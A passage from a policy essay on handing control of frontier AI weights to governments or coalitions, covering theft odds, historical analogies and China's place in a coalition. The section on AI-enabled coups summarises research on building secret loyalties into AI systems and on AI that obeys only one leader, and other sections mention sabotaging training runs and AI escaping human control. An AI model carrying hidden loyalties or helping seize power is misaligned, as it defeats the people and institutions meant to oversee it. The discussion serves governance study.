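A transfer carries risks besides the old owner keeping a copy of the model's weights. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights in transit, a general or a president might seize them, or the organisation that holds them might collapse during the handoff. Theft, seizure and collapse could happen at any time, but a transfer makes most of them more likely.

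In ordinary work, hardly anyone needs to read all of a model's weights. RAND, an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a developer can keep them behind interfaces that let staff use the model without copying it. During a handoff, however, somebody has to copy all the weights, send them, and keep the originals until the recipient confirms that the copy works, so at least two complete sets exist for a while. The recipient's engineers and the inspectors also need access that nobody needed before.

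During a transfer, two security teams may be responsible for the same machines for some weeks, under different rules. Each may mistake an intruder for someone the other has authorised. The staff who would notice something odd may be angry about the new owner or busy looking for other jobs. If the timetable is public, a thief can plan around it.

### What extra copies do to the odds

Suppose nine countries each keep a full copy of the weights, and each site has an independent 3 per cent chance of a theft in any year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24 per cent. A single theft would give the thief the whole model.

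The first year would probably be worse. If the company kept its three sites running during the handoff, and each of the nine new sites was twice as likely to be robbed because its guards and procedures were untested, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.97³ × 0.94⁹, or 48 per cent.

The founders in MacAskill's plan would instead hold shares of a key to the encrypted weights, and any six of the nine could unlock them. If a thief has a 3 per cent chance of getting each share, the chance of losing six or more in a year is

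Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97⁹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 9,

which comes to about one in 18 million.

That figure assumes that the thefts are independent, but an agency that can rob one site can probably rob several, particularly if all nine bought the same equipment from the same supplier. If there were a 1 per cent yearly chance that an attacker found a weakness common to all of them, the real risk would be about 1 per cent, roughly 180,000 times the calculated risk. Splitting the key would still be much safer than storing nine full copies. But splitting the key protects only a stored model. If all nine sites ran the model, the risk would again be near 24 per cent.

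### Spies inside joint projects

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and become a citizen, arrived in the United States in December 1943 with the British scientists joining the atomic bomb programme. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted them. Britain's security service had old reports of his politics, but his employers needed physicists. He worked at Los Alamos from August 1944, and in 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Historians often estimate that he and other spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

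Each government had a security system, but nobody had checked Fuchs to the standard that the joint project needed. Congress stopped atomic sharing with Britain in August 1946, but he had already passed on secrets. His arrest by Britain in February 1950 also helped end the two governments' talks on returning to fuller atomic cooperation.

From 1972, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for an Amsterdam engineering firm rather than for Urenco itself. The firm did work for Urenco's Dutch partner. Khan's clearance covered only less sensitive material, yet he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in late 1974 the firm asked him to help translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch. The designs were in the Netherlands because Urenco's partners were pooling their technology. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions about Khan. The firm moved Khan to other work in October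 1975, and he left for Pakistan that December with design information and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts.

Pakistan built an enrichment programme on what Khan took, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had not properly reached him. Urenco's three governments could each veto an export, but this did not stop Khan, who took the technology without seeking approval. Their rules were strictest for decisions the governments made together and weakest at a subcontractor.

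Both men took know-how, which is far harder to contain than model weights, according to a later RAND report on protecting AI research. A joint AI project would have to share such know-how more widely, because partners who learned nothing would have little reason to stay.

### The generals' revolt in Algiers

In April 1961 France was preparing its fourth nuclear test, in the Sahara, then part of French Algeria. On 22 April, four generals who opposed Algerian independence announced on the radio that the army had taken control of Algeria and the Sahara. The revolt lasted four days, according to *The Algiers Putsch* (Vaïsse, 2021). France exploded the device on 25 April, during the revolt.

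In the popular account, scientists hurried the test to keep the bomb out of the rebels' hands. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) leaves open whether Paris moved the date, but says the generals "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device". According to Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), a study by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais found that the plotters seemed uninterested in the device or unaware of its value, and that President de Gaulle also wanted the test as a display of authority.

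France was lucky in how the rebels behaved. For several days a nuclear device sat in territory that mutinous officers claimed to command, and the government's surest way to keep it from them was to detonate it. Destroying an AI model at a threatened site would be less effective, because the government would have to be certain that nobody had already sent a copy elsewhere.

The Evian Accords of March 1962 let France keep its nuclear test sites in Algeria until 1967. France carried out 11 underground nuclear explosions there after Algeria became independent in July 1962, according to an article in Jadaliyya, a magazine on the Middle East. The new state gained its territory without control of these dangerous facilities, which was safer for France than a quick handover but hardly what Algerians had fought for.

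### When the owner collapses

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four new countries, with no agreement on who would succeed it as their owner. Besides the weapons in Russia, Ukraine had roughly 1,900 long-range warheads, Kazakhstan 1,400 and Belarus about 80, along with thousands of shorter-range weapons. Ukraine claimed administrative command of the units on its soil, while Moscow kept the missile launch codes, so for a time the same soldiers answered to two governments.

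Separating the weapons from the codes made this less dangerous than it sounds. Ukraine could have tried to bypass the codes, but that would have taken time, which diplomats used to negotiate. The shorter-range weapons were back in Russia by May 1992, and the last long-range warheads followed from Kazakhstan in 1995 and from Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

The United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. In late 1991 Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on this work, under a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The programme continued under later budgets and paid for safer containers and railway wagons and for the destruction of missiles and silos. In 1994, with the Kazakh government's agreement, an American team packed up about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for some two dozen bombs, at a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan and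 flew it to the United States. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia also set up a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they had less reason to sell their skills abroad.

An AI company could go bankrupt in the middle of a handoff, and its creditors would then treat its model weights as an asset to sell. Foreign intelligence services would be tempted to recruit guards and engineers who had stopped being paid. The parties could deal with this cheaply by setting up a fund beforehand to pay the staff and guards to stay for a year. Locking the weights with codes, as is done with nuclear weapons, would be harder, because a company has to unlock its weights to do any business with them.

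### When the staff refuse

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Unusually, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business and owed its duty to humanity instead of investors. The board's legal right to dismiss him was not in serious doubt. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

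OpenAI's board had authority over the company but little other power. Microsoft supplied the compute and held a licence to the technology, so the staff could have resumed their work there. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The directors explained themselves so vaguely that even staff who worried about safety had little basis for supporting them.

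A government or an international body could end up in that board's position, with valid legal title to a company whose staff would rather work for somebody else. It would have more power than the directors had, since it could restrict what the staff did next or where they got chips, but it could not make them do good research. Whether this is a danger depends on who is taking over, because the threat of a mass departure would also restrain a reckless new owner. It may be the only restraint that works in the first weeks, before any board or inspector is in place.

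### How well companies guard their weights

RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribery to military takeover. It defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable states. Level 5 is for systems that those states have made a top priority. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states, and nearly all of them were worried about insiders.

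In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who helps to lead an industry group working on level 5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3 (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). Security had improved very little a year and a half later. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

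Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But by the company's own account, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the security standard for its stronger models covers criminals, terrorists, ordinary employees and untargeted state hacking, and the company expects to need a higher standard against states that try to steal its weights. Faisal reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks as out of scope for its present safeguards, and added that no frontier developer did better.

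Several incidents show where the weak places are:

- **A contractor.** On the day in April 2026 when Anthropic announced that it would restrict Claude Mythos Preview, members of a private online forum began using it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, helped the group. Its members reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it had no sign that the access went beyond the contractor.
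- **An employee, allegedly.** A former OpenAI engineer will stand trial on 20 January, accused of hiding a recorder in a meeting room that executives used (Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors persuaded a judge to keep the engineer in custody by citing "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. No court has decided whether the accusation is true.
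- **Customers.** In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation on a large scale (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)).
- **Other companies' AI.** That same month, participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. This was a sanctioned test, but the same help is available to people without permission.

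None of these reports describes the theft of a leading company's unpublished weights, but that is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the serious state operations they knew of had never become public, and the best-hidden intruders often go undetected for years.

The forum seems to have gained access to Mythos in much the same way Khan gained access to centrifuge technology. A handoff would put more people in the forum member's position, because it would bring in contractors, auditors and foreign partners.

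### Coups with AI

Soldiers helped to defeat the generals in Algiers. Conscripts heard de Gaulle's 23 April appeal to the nation on their transistor radios, and many refused to follow the rebels. Coups have usually needed the cooperation, or at least the indifference, of many people.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for many people to cooperate in a coup. They describe three routes. A head of state or a company's leader could replace officials, soldiers or engineers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others then adopt, perhaps across a whole army. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that surpasses everyone else at planning strategy, breaking into computers and designing weapons, and use it before others know what it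 can do.

The proposed remedies mostly involve spreading access and putting limits in writing early. Developers and governments would agree on rules against using AI to seize power, train the systems to follow those rules, and let outsiders audit the systems for hidden loyalties. Several bodies, including legislatures and courts, would have access to the strongest models. Armed forces would buy from more than one supplier so that no single hidden loyalty could affect all of their equipment.

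This argument concerns systems that do not fully exist, and it is weaker if rival companies or states have models nearly as good, because an attempted coup would then face opponents with comparable AI. But a handoff can remove that protection. Merging several developers into one project gives whoever runs it the sole access that the third route requires, just when the new board is least established. Losing staff after a takeover would also make the first route more tempting, since AI may be the quickest replacement for researchers who have resigned.

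### Whether government custody is safer

On the evidence above, companies cannot defend themselves alone against the best state attackers. Thiergart thinks level 5 requires government and industry to work together, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND for the view that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government help. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher want Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility rather than a business decision.

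The case against government custody is that it puts everything worth stealing in one place. Suppose five companies each have a 3 per cent yearly chance of losing their weights. The chance that at least one of them does is 14 per cent. A single government site with a 1 per cent chance would be far safer, and it would remain safer until its own risk passed 14 per cent. But the single site would also hold the combined know-how of all five companies, so every hostile intelligence service would concentrate on it. Governments are also vulnerable to theft. RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several American intelligence agencies.

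Government custody also doesn't protect the weights from the people who run the government. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, and it warns that companies will find their weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use force or hacking at home. Davidson et al. are wary of a single project for a related reason. Government custody therefore probably lowers the risk of theft and raises the risk of seizure, and which matters more depends on how far the courts and the legislature can still check the government.

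Thiergart suggests two measures for governments that would rather strengthen the companies than replace them. Intelligence agencies could test the companies' defences, and governments could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to developers that reach a high security level. Companies are already hiring people with intelligence expertise, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Thiergart also doubts that the usual methods of secret programmes would suit AI. She thinks that dividing researchers into groups that cannot share information would slow them down badly, and that few would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert.

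Level 5 security takes a long time to build, whoever holds the weights. The first edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff skills because organisations must plan them years ahead. A government that took over a developer during a crisis would have to either leave the weights under the protection it had just judged inadequate or hurriedly move them to a site not designed for them.

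## Admitting rival powers to a coalition

A coalition that guarded its weights well would still have to decide how to treat the strongest country outside it, which in the plans described above is China. The United States and its allies could exclude China, offer it benefits for staying out of the race, or give it votes in the coalition.

A rival excluded from the coalition gets no benefits from it and shares no information with it. The rival can keep racing with its own chips and researchers, publish its models to undercut the coalition's business, steal the coalition's model weights or sabotage its data centres.

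A rival that accepted benefits for staying out of the race would get access to models and perhaps some income. It would have to show inspectors enough of its computing to prove that it was not training a frontier model. It would also grow weaker relative to the coalition every month. If it felt cheated, it could start racing again, but from further behind.

A rival admitted with voting rights would have some say over training and release, and it would learn much more about the technology. In return, it would have to open its data centres to the same checks as other members and probably close or merge its own frontier project. It could also use its votes to delay the coalition, or leave with what it had learned.

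Suppose a rival that stays out of the race gets 40 if the coalition keeps its promises and 10 if it doesn't, while a rival that races gets 100 if it wins and 10 if it loses. If the rival trusts the promises with probability *q*, staying out is worth 10 + 30*q*. If its chance of winning is *p*, racing is worth 10 + 90*p*. It will race whenever *p* is more than a third of *q*. A rival that fully trusted the coalition would race only if its chance of winning were above one in three, but one that gave the promises a 50% chance of being kept would race at anything above one in six. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the danger that the winner loses control of the AI. But it shows why generous benefits may achieve little without a way to make the promises believable.

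### The threat of sabotage

A rival that could not win the AI race might still be able to stop another from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will threaten to disable one another's AI projects, and that these threats could prevent a race. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

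Their argument begins with a project that hands all of its AI research over to AI, which might make its lead suddenly grow very large. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think this would endanger a rival whether or not the owners kept control of the AI, so the rival would have a reason to stop the project early. It could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then attack power supplies and cooling systems through computer networks, and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expects this has much less reason to start such a project.

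Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that this standoff already exists. To keep it from turning into war, they want governments to tell one another which steps would bring which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and accept AI-assisted inspections that reveal as little as possible.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the threat depends on seeing what the other side is doing, which is harder than its proponents admit. A government that sees too little may act too late, and one that misreads what it sees may bomb a harmless project. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, identifies a related assumption, that outsiders can detect some stage of progress at which an attack would prevent superintelligence.

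Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. The security a coalition needs against theft would therefore push its rival towards the most violent option.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Defenders of mutual sabotage as a deterrent reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most likely route to dominance is fully autonomous AI research, which could be volatile enough to upset that balance. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, expects China to follow American projects closely, but observes that influential people there seem more sceptical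 than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This matters because a government that doesn't expect a project to produce superintelligence has no reason to risk a war to stop it.

Some critics object to the threats themselves. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, called them "unilateral and coercive", and the defenders replied that the threats are self-defence, not aggression. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. They draw on the Cold War, when weapons that could survive a surprise attack, such as missile submarines, gave both superpowers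 less reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues need nearly the opposite, because their standoff works only while AI projects remain easy to damage.

I don't expect threats of sabotage to keep the peace for a decade. But they may cause enough worry to get China a serious offer, particularly while American data centres are vulnerable.

### What MacAskill offers China

MacAskill's plan combines two of the options. China could stay outside in "good standing" and collect benefits, or join and buy voting shares. It could not be a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse. He concedes that his project is less likely to include China than a UN-led one, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

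To be in good standing, China would have to keep to the training limit and not attack members, which would mean giving up its two main sources of leverage, racing and sabotage. Forethought's draft treaty offers a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" on top of profits, access to models and the promise about sovereignty. China would have no obvious way to enforce any of this once members had AGI.

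China also would not decide whether it had met the conditions. Under the draft, major decisions include determining a country's standing and whether to turn away an applicant that is willing to invest. Because the draft omits the founders' rule, the United States might be able to make both decisions alone. Even with that rule, China would depend on the other founders, most of which are American military allies.

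Full membership would let China buy the most advanced chips, though that may be worth less than it looks, since Beijing has already told its largest companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. China would also gain votes, but not enough to matter much, because even if it bought every share open to later members, the United States could still reach two thirds with the other founders' votes.

To ease China's entry, the draft treaty excludes Taiwan from the founders but invites it to join as an ordinary member under the name "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan has already sat alongside China under that name in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) since 1991. But the terms are poor for Taiwan, which makes the chips the project would depend on, yet would have neither a founder's vote nor a founder's share of the key to the weights. It would also have good reason to fear a settlement between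 the United States and China. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump on 19 November 2026, he raised Taiwan immediately after AI, according to People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

### Would Beijing accept an American majority?

China's proposals suggest that it would not join a coalition of American allies that licensed everyone else's training runs. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The Soviet Union raised similar objections to the United Nations plan to control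 atomic energy and to Intelsat, and set up Intersputnik as an alternative to Intelsat.

China accepts unequal votes in some organisations. It belongs to the International Monetary Fund, where major decisions need 85 per cent of the votes and the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them alone. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded, major decisions need 75 per cent and China has about 26 per cent, enough to block them. China therefore tolerates an American veto at an international lender but prefers to hold the veto itself. Neither institution gives one country an outright majority or controls a technology that could decide a war.

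Chinese experts who favour cooperation have more modest aims. One Tsinghua University scholar calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" with the United States "unrealistic", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. She recommends cooperating on narrow subjects, such as model testing methods, joint exercises and incident reporting. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Beijing might accept limits on training if they bound the United States equally, as in the two-country council that Scher and colleagues propose, but it would be much less likely to accept an American majority.

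### West Germany and the Ruhr

Coalitions have admitted former enemies before. In 1949 the United States, Britain, France and the three Benelux countries set up an authority to divide the coal, coke and steel of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, between German use and export. West Germany joined that year with three of the 15 votes. The Allies also limited West Germany's steel production.

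In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under one authority, so that war between the two countries would become "materially impossible". Six countries signed the treaty for the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. Its High Authority had nine members, including two each from France and West Germany, the most any country could have. It could fine companies, tax their output and forbid subsidies, but the companies kept their mines and mills. The Ruhr authority and the limits on German steel ended after the Community began work in 1952.

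West Germany gave up little real control, because its industry was already under foreign supervision. The new body supervised French industry under the same rules. France gained a dependable supply of the Ruhr coke its steelworks needed. The United States pressed both sides to agree because it wanted a strong Western Europe against the Soviet Union, and the Korean War made the need for German steel more urgent.

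China in 2026 is in nearly the opposite position. No foreign power occupies it, and only its own government supervises its AI companies, so joining an American-led body would take power away from Beijing, whereas the Community gave power back to Bonn. No third country threatens both China and the United States. The closest equivalents are terrorists with powerful models and AI that escapes human control. The useful lesson is that West Germany accepted supervision because the countries supervising it accepted it too.

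### Russia and the space station

Russia's entry into the International Space Station is closer to a partnership between rivals, although the Soviet Union had dissolved almost two years earlier. The United States had been planning a station with Europe, Canada and Japan since the 1980s. By 1993 the project was so late and expensive that the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. Russia had long experience of keeping crews in orbit on its own station, Mir, but its space industry was running out of money.

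American officials also worried that unpaid Russian engineers would sell missile technology abroad. That July, Russia agreed to restrict a sale of rocket-engine technology to India, and in September the two governments announced that they would build a station together. The United States paid Russia about $400 million for visits to Mir and related work. The partnership therefore gave the United States both expertise and a promise about weapons.

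The 1998 agreement gave the United States the leading role in managing the International Space Station, while each partner kept legal control of its own modules. Russian engines kept the station in orbit, and American solar panels supplied most of its power, so neither country could easily run it alone. This dependence delayed the station when a crucial Russian module arrived about two years late. But the partnership continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

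Russia accepted American leadership of the space station project when it was poor and had something the project needed, whereas China has money and its own frontier AI industry. Excluding China could also lead it to build a rival project. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval, and by the end of 2022 China had finished its own space station. An AI project would also be harder to divide into interdependent parts, because a partner that copied the finished model would no longer need the others.

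### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this their only concrete understanding on AI up to that point, and says the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration.

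Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to discuss keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other private groups, while China wanted technical rather than political talks. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

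Later that month the two presidents agreed in Washington on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not settle on a name for the dialogue, which is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the official American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

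A warning channel transfers none of the six parts of control, but it would reduce one danger of the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The Tsinghua scholar warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

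At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". But Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American restrictions on AI chips were straining the truce between the two countries. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

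### Wider proposals

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China signed.

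Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister's office says Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the compact a better starting point than the Paris Call, but Trump's opposition to global rules could defeat either the compact or Guterres's framework.

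Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested that the United States use its lead to build an international system for making AI safer, possibly including China. He gave the IAEA as a model. The Cairo Review calls this an important shift because it takes account of Beijing's suspicion of American developers' ties to their government.

All of these bodies would inspect AI or coordinate governments, and none would own models or data centres, which makes them easier for rivals to join. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the IAEA in 1957, eight years after their talks on an atomic authority stopped. One reason is that the agency required little of them. It inspects mainly countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency on the same terms might attract both Washington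 and Beijing, but it would leave the two leading countries almost free of inspection. Negotiators would have to extend its checks to American and Chinese training runs, which would bring back the objections that the IAEA's founders avoided.

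## Reversing a transfer of control

Members of an international AI body might later leave it, or the body might break up. Governments can easily reverse some parts of a handoff by selling shares back, returning a data centre to its former owner or repealing a law that gave officials a veto over releases. Staff can go back to their old employer if they want to and it still exists. But a government that returns model weights and know-how still has a copy of the weights and still knows what it learned.

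A reversal leaves more holders of the technology than there were before the handoff. Suppose a company gives everything it has to its government, which shares it with eight allies. The project then fails, and the governments return the company's shares and data centres. The company can operate again, but nine governments may also have its model weights and much of its know-how. Whether they become competitors depends mainly on how many chips each one has.

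### Intelsat becomes a company

Intelsat lost its monopoly in the 1980s. President Reagan declared in 1984 that competing systems were in the American national interest (Katkin 2005, *Communication Breakdown?*). Every other member of Intelsat backed a resolution against new transatlantic systems, but American regulators licensed one anyway. By 2000 more than 200 commercial satellites were in orbit, fewer than 20 of them Intelsat's, and undersea cables had taken much of its telephone traffic. Forethought adds that Intelsat could not charge some countries more than others, so when competition lowered its prices in rich countries, it had to lower them in poor ones too.

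Intelsat's members decided in 1999 to turn it into a company. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to shut Intelsat out of most of the American market if it did not privatize. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a new company registered in Bermuda, and members received shares in proportion to their investment, according to Hecker (2005), in *Telecommunications*. The treaty amendments for the change took effect only in November 2004, more than three years after the transfer. Private investors bought the company in January 2005 for $5 billion, including debt. American law bars the former members from regaining control.

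Poor countries feared that a private owner would neglect them, so the members kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to see that the company went on serving every country. The company also promised the poorest countries fixed prices for 12 years. ITSO has no satellites, and the company pays its budget. Conny Kullman signed the agreement between them for both sides, moments before he stopped running the treaty organisation and remained only the company's chief executive.

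ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) says that Intelsat later paid much less than the agreement required. ITSO began arbitration in 2019, but Intelsat's bankruptcy prevented a ruling. Intelsat also argued, unsuccessfully, that bankruptcy law let it cancel the agreement, but the legal question was never settled. ITSO still owes money to member states that supported it during the bankruptcy. The satellite operator SES bought Intelsat in July 2025, and the American telecoms regulator, the FCC (2025), found that the purchase would not affect Intelsat's ability to meet its public duties.

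An AI consortium that sold its models to investors would have similar trouble protecting promises to other countries, such as cheap access. A body set up to enforce those promises would need its own income and some physical means of pressure, such as continued ownership of the chips.

### America sells its uranium enrichment business

The American government had enriched uranium since the 1940s. In 1992 Congress moved the work to a government corporation, USEC, which the government sold on the stock market in 1998. USEC's president had told Congress that the sale would mean "the elimination of the U.S. Government from the uranium enrichment business" (quoted in *Background and Excerpts from GAO Report*, from Senator Markey's office). Representative Dan Schaefer worried that the government might be "forced back into this business". Less than three years after the sale, critics thought this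 was already happening (Government Executive, 2001).

USEC enriched uranium in plants it leased from the government, using a technique some 60 years old. The last plant, in Kentucky, needed about as much electricity as the city of Memphis. Competitors had better technology, and demand fell after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. USEC stopped enriching uranium in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. That left the United States with no working enrichment plant that used American technology, though its tritium policy requires one.

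GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the department had contributed about $280 million to USEC's work on new centrifuges in two years. In one deal, the department acquired enriched uranium from USEC for national security and returned it a year later. The department took over management of the centrifuge work in April 2014. USEC emerged from bankruptcy as Centrus Energy, which announced another government contract, for $900 million, in July 2026 (*Centrus Signs Contract with Department of Energy for $900 Million Award*).

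A government corporation with the same old plants would also have lost money, so privatisation was not the only cause. But the government had sold a business it needed, and it had to pay to rebuild the capability. A government that returned an AI project to private owners could keep a copy of the models, so it would not lose access at once. Without the staff, though, it would soon fall behind and depend on the new owners for better models.

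### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute with inspectors, but suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. That deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December.

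On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It claimed that it had already served 89 days of its notice in 1993 and needed only one more. The other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was legal. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested its first bomb.

North Korea extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that inspectors had watched for eight years. Its inspection agreement applied only while it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so leaving the treaty ended the inspectors' legal right to return. The treaty had no rule about what a departing member must give back. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to require that buyers return the equipment on request if they end their inspection agreements. This lets exporters reclaim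 a reactor, at least on paper, but they cannot take back the training of the people who run it.

### Britain leaves Euratom

When Britain decided to leave the European Union, its government concluded that it also had to leave Euratom. Since 2009, the Euratom treaty had allowed members to leave through the EU's exit clause, Article 50, which sets a two-year notice period that the members can extend by unanimous agreement.

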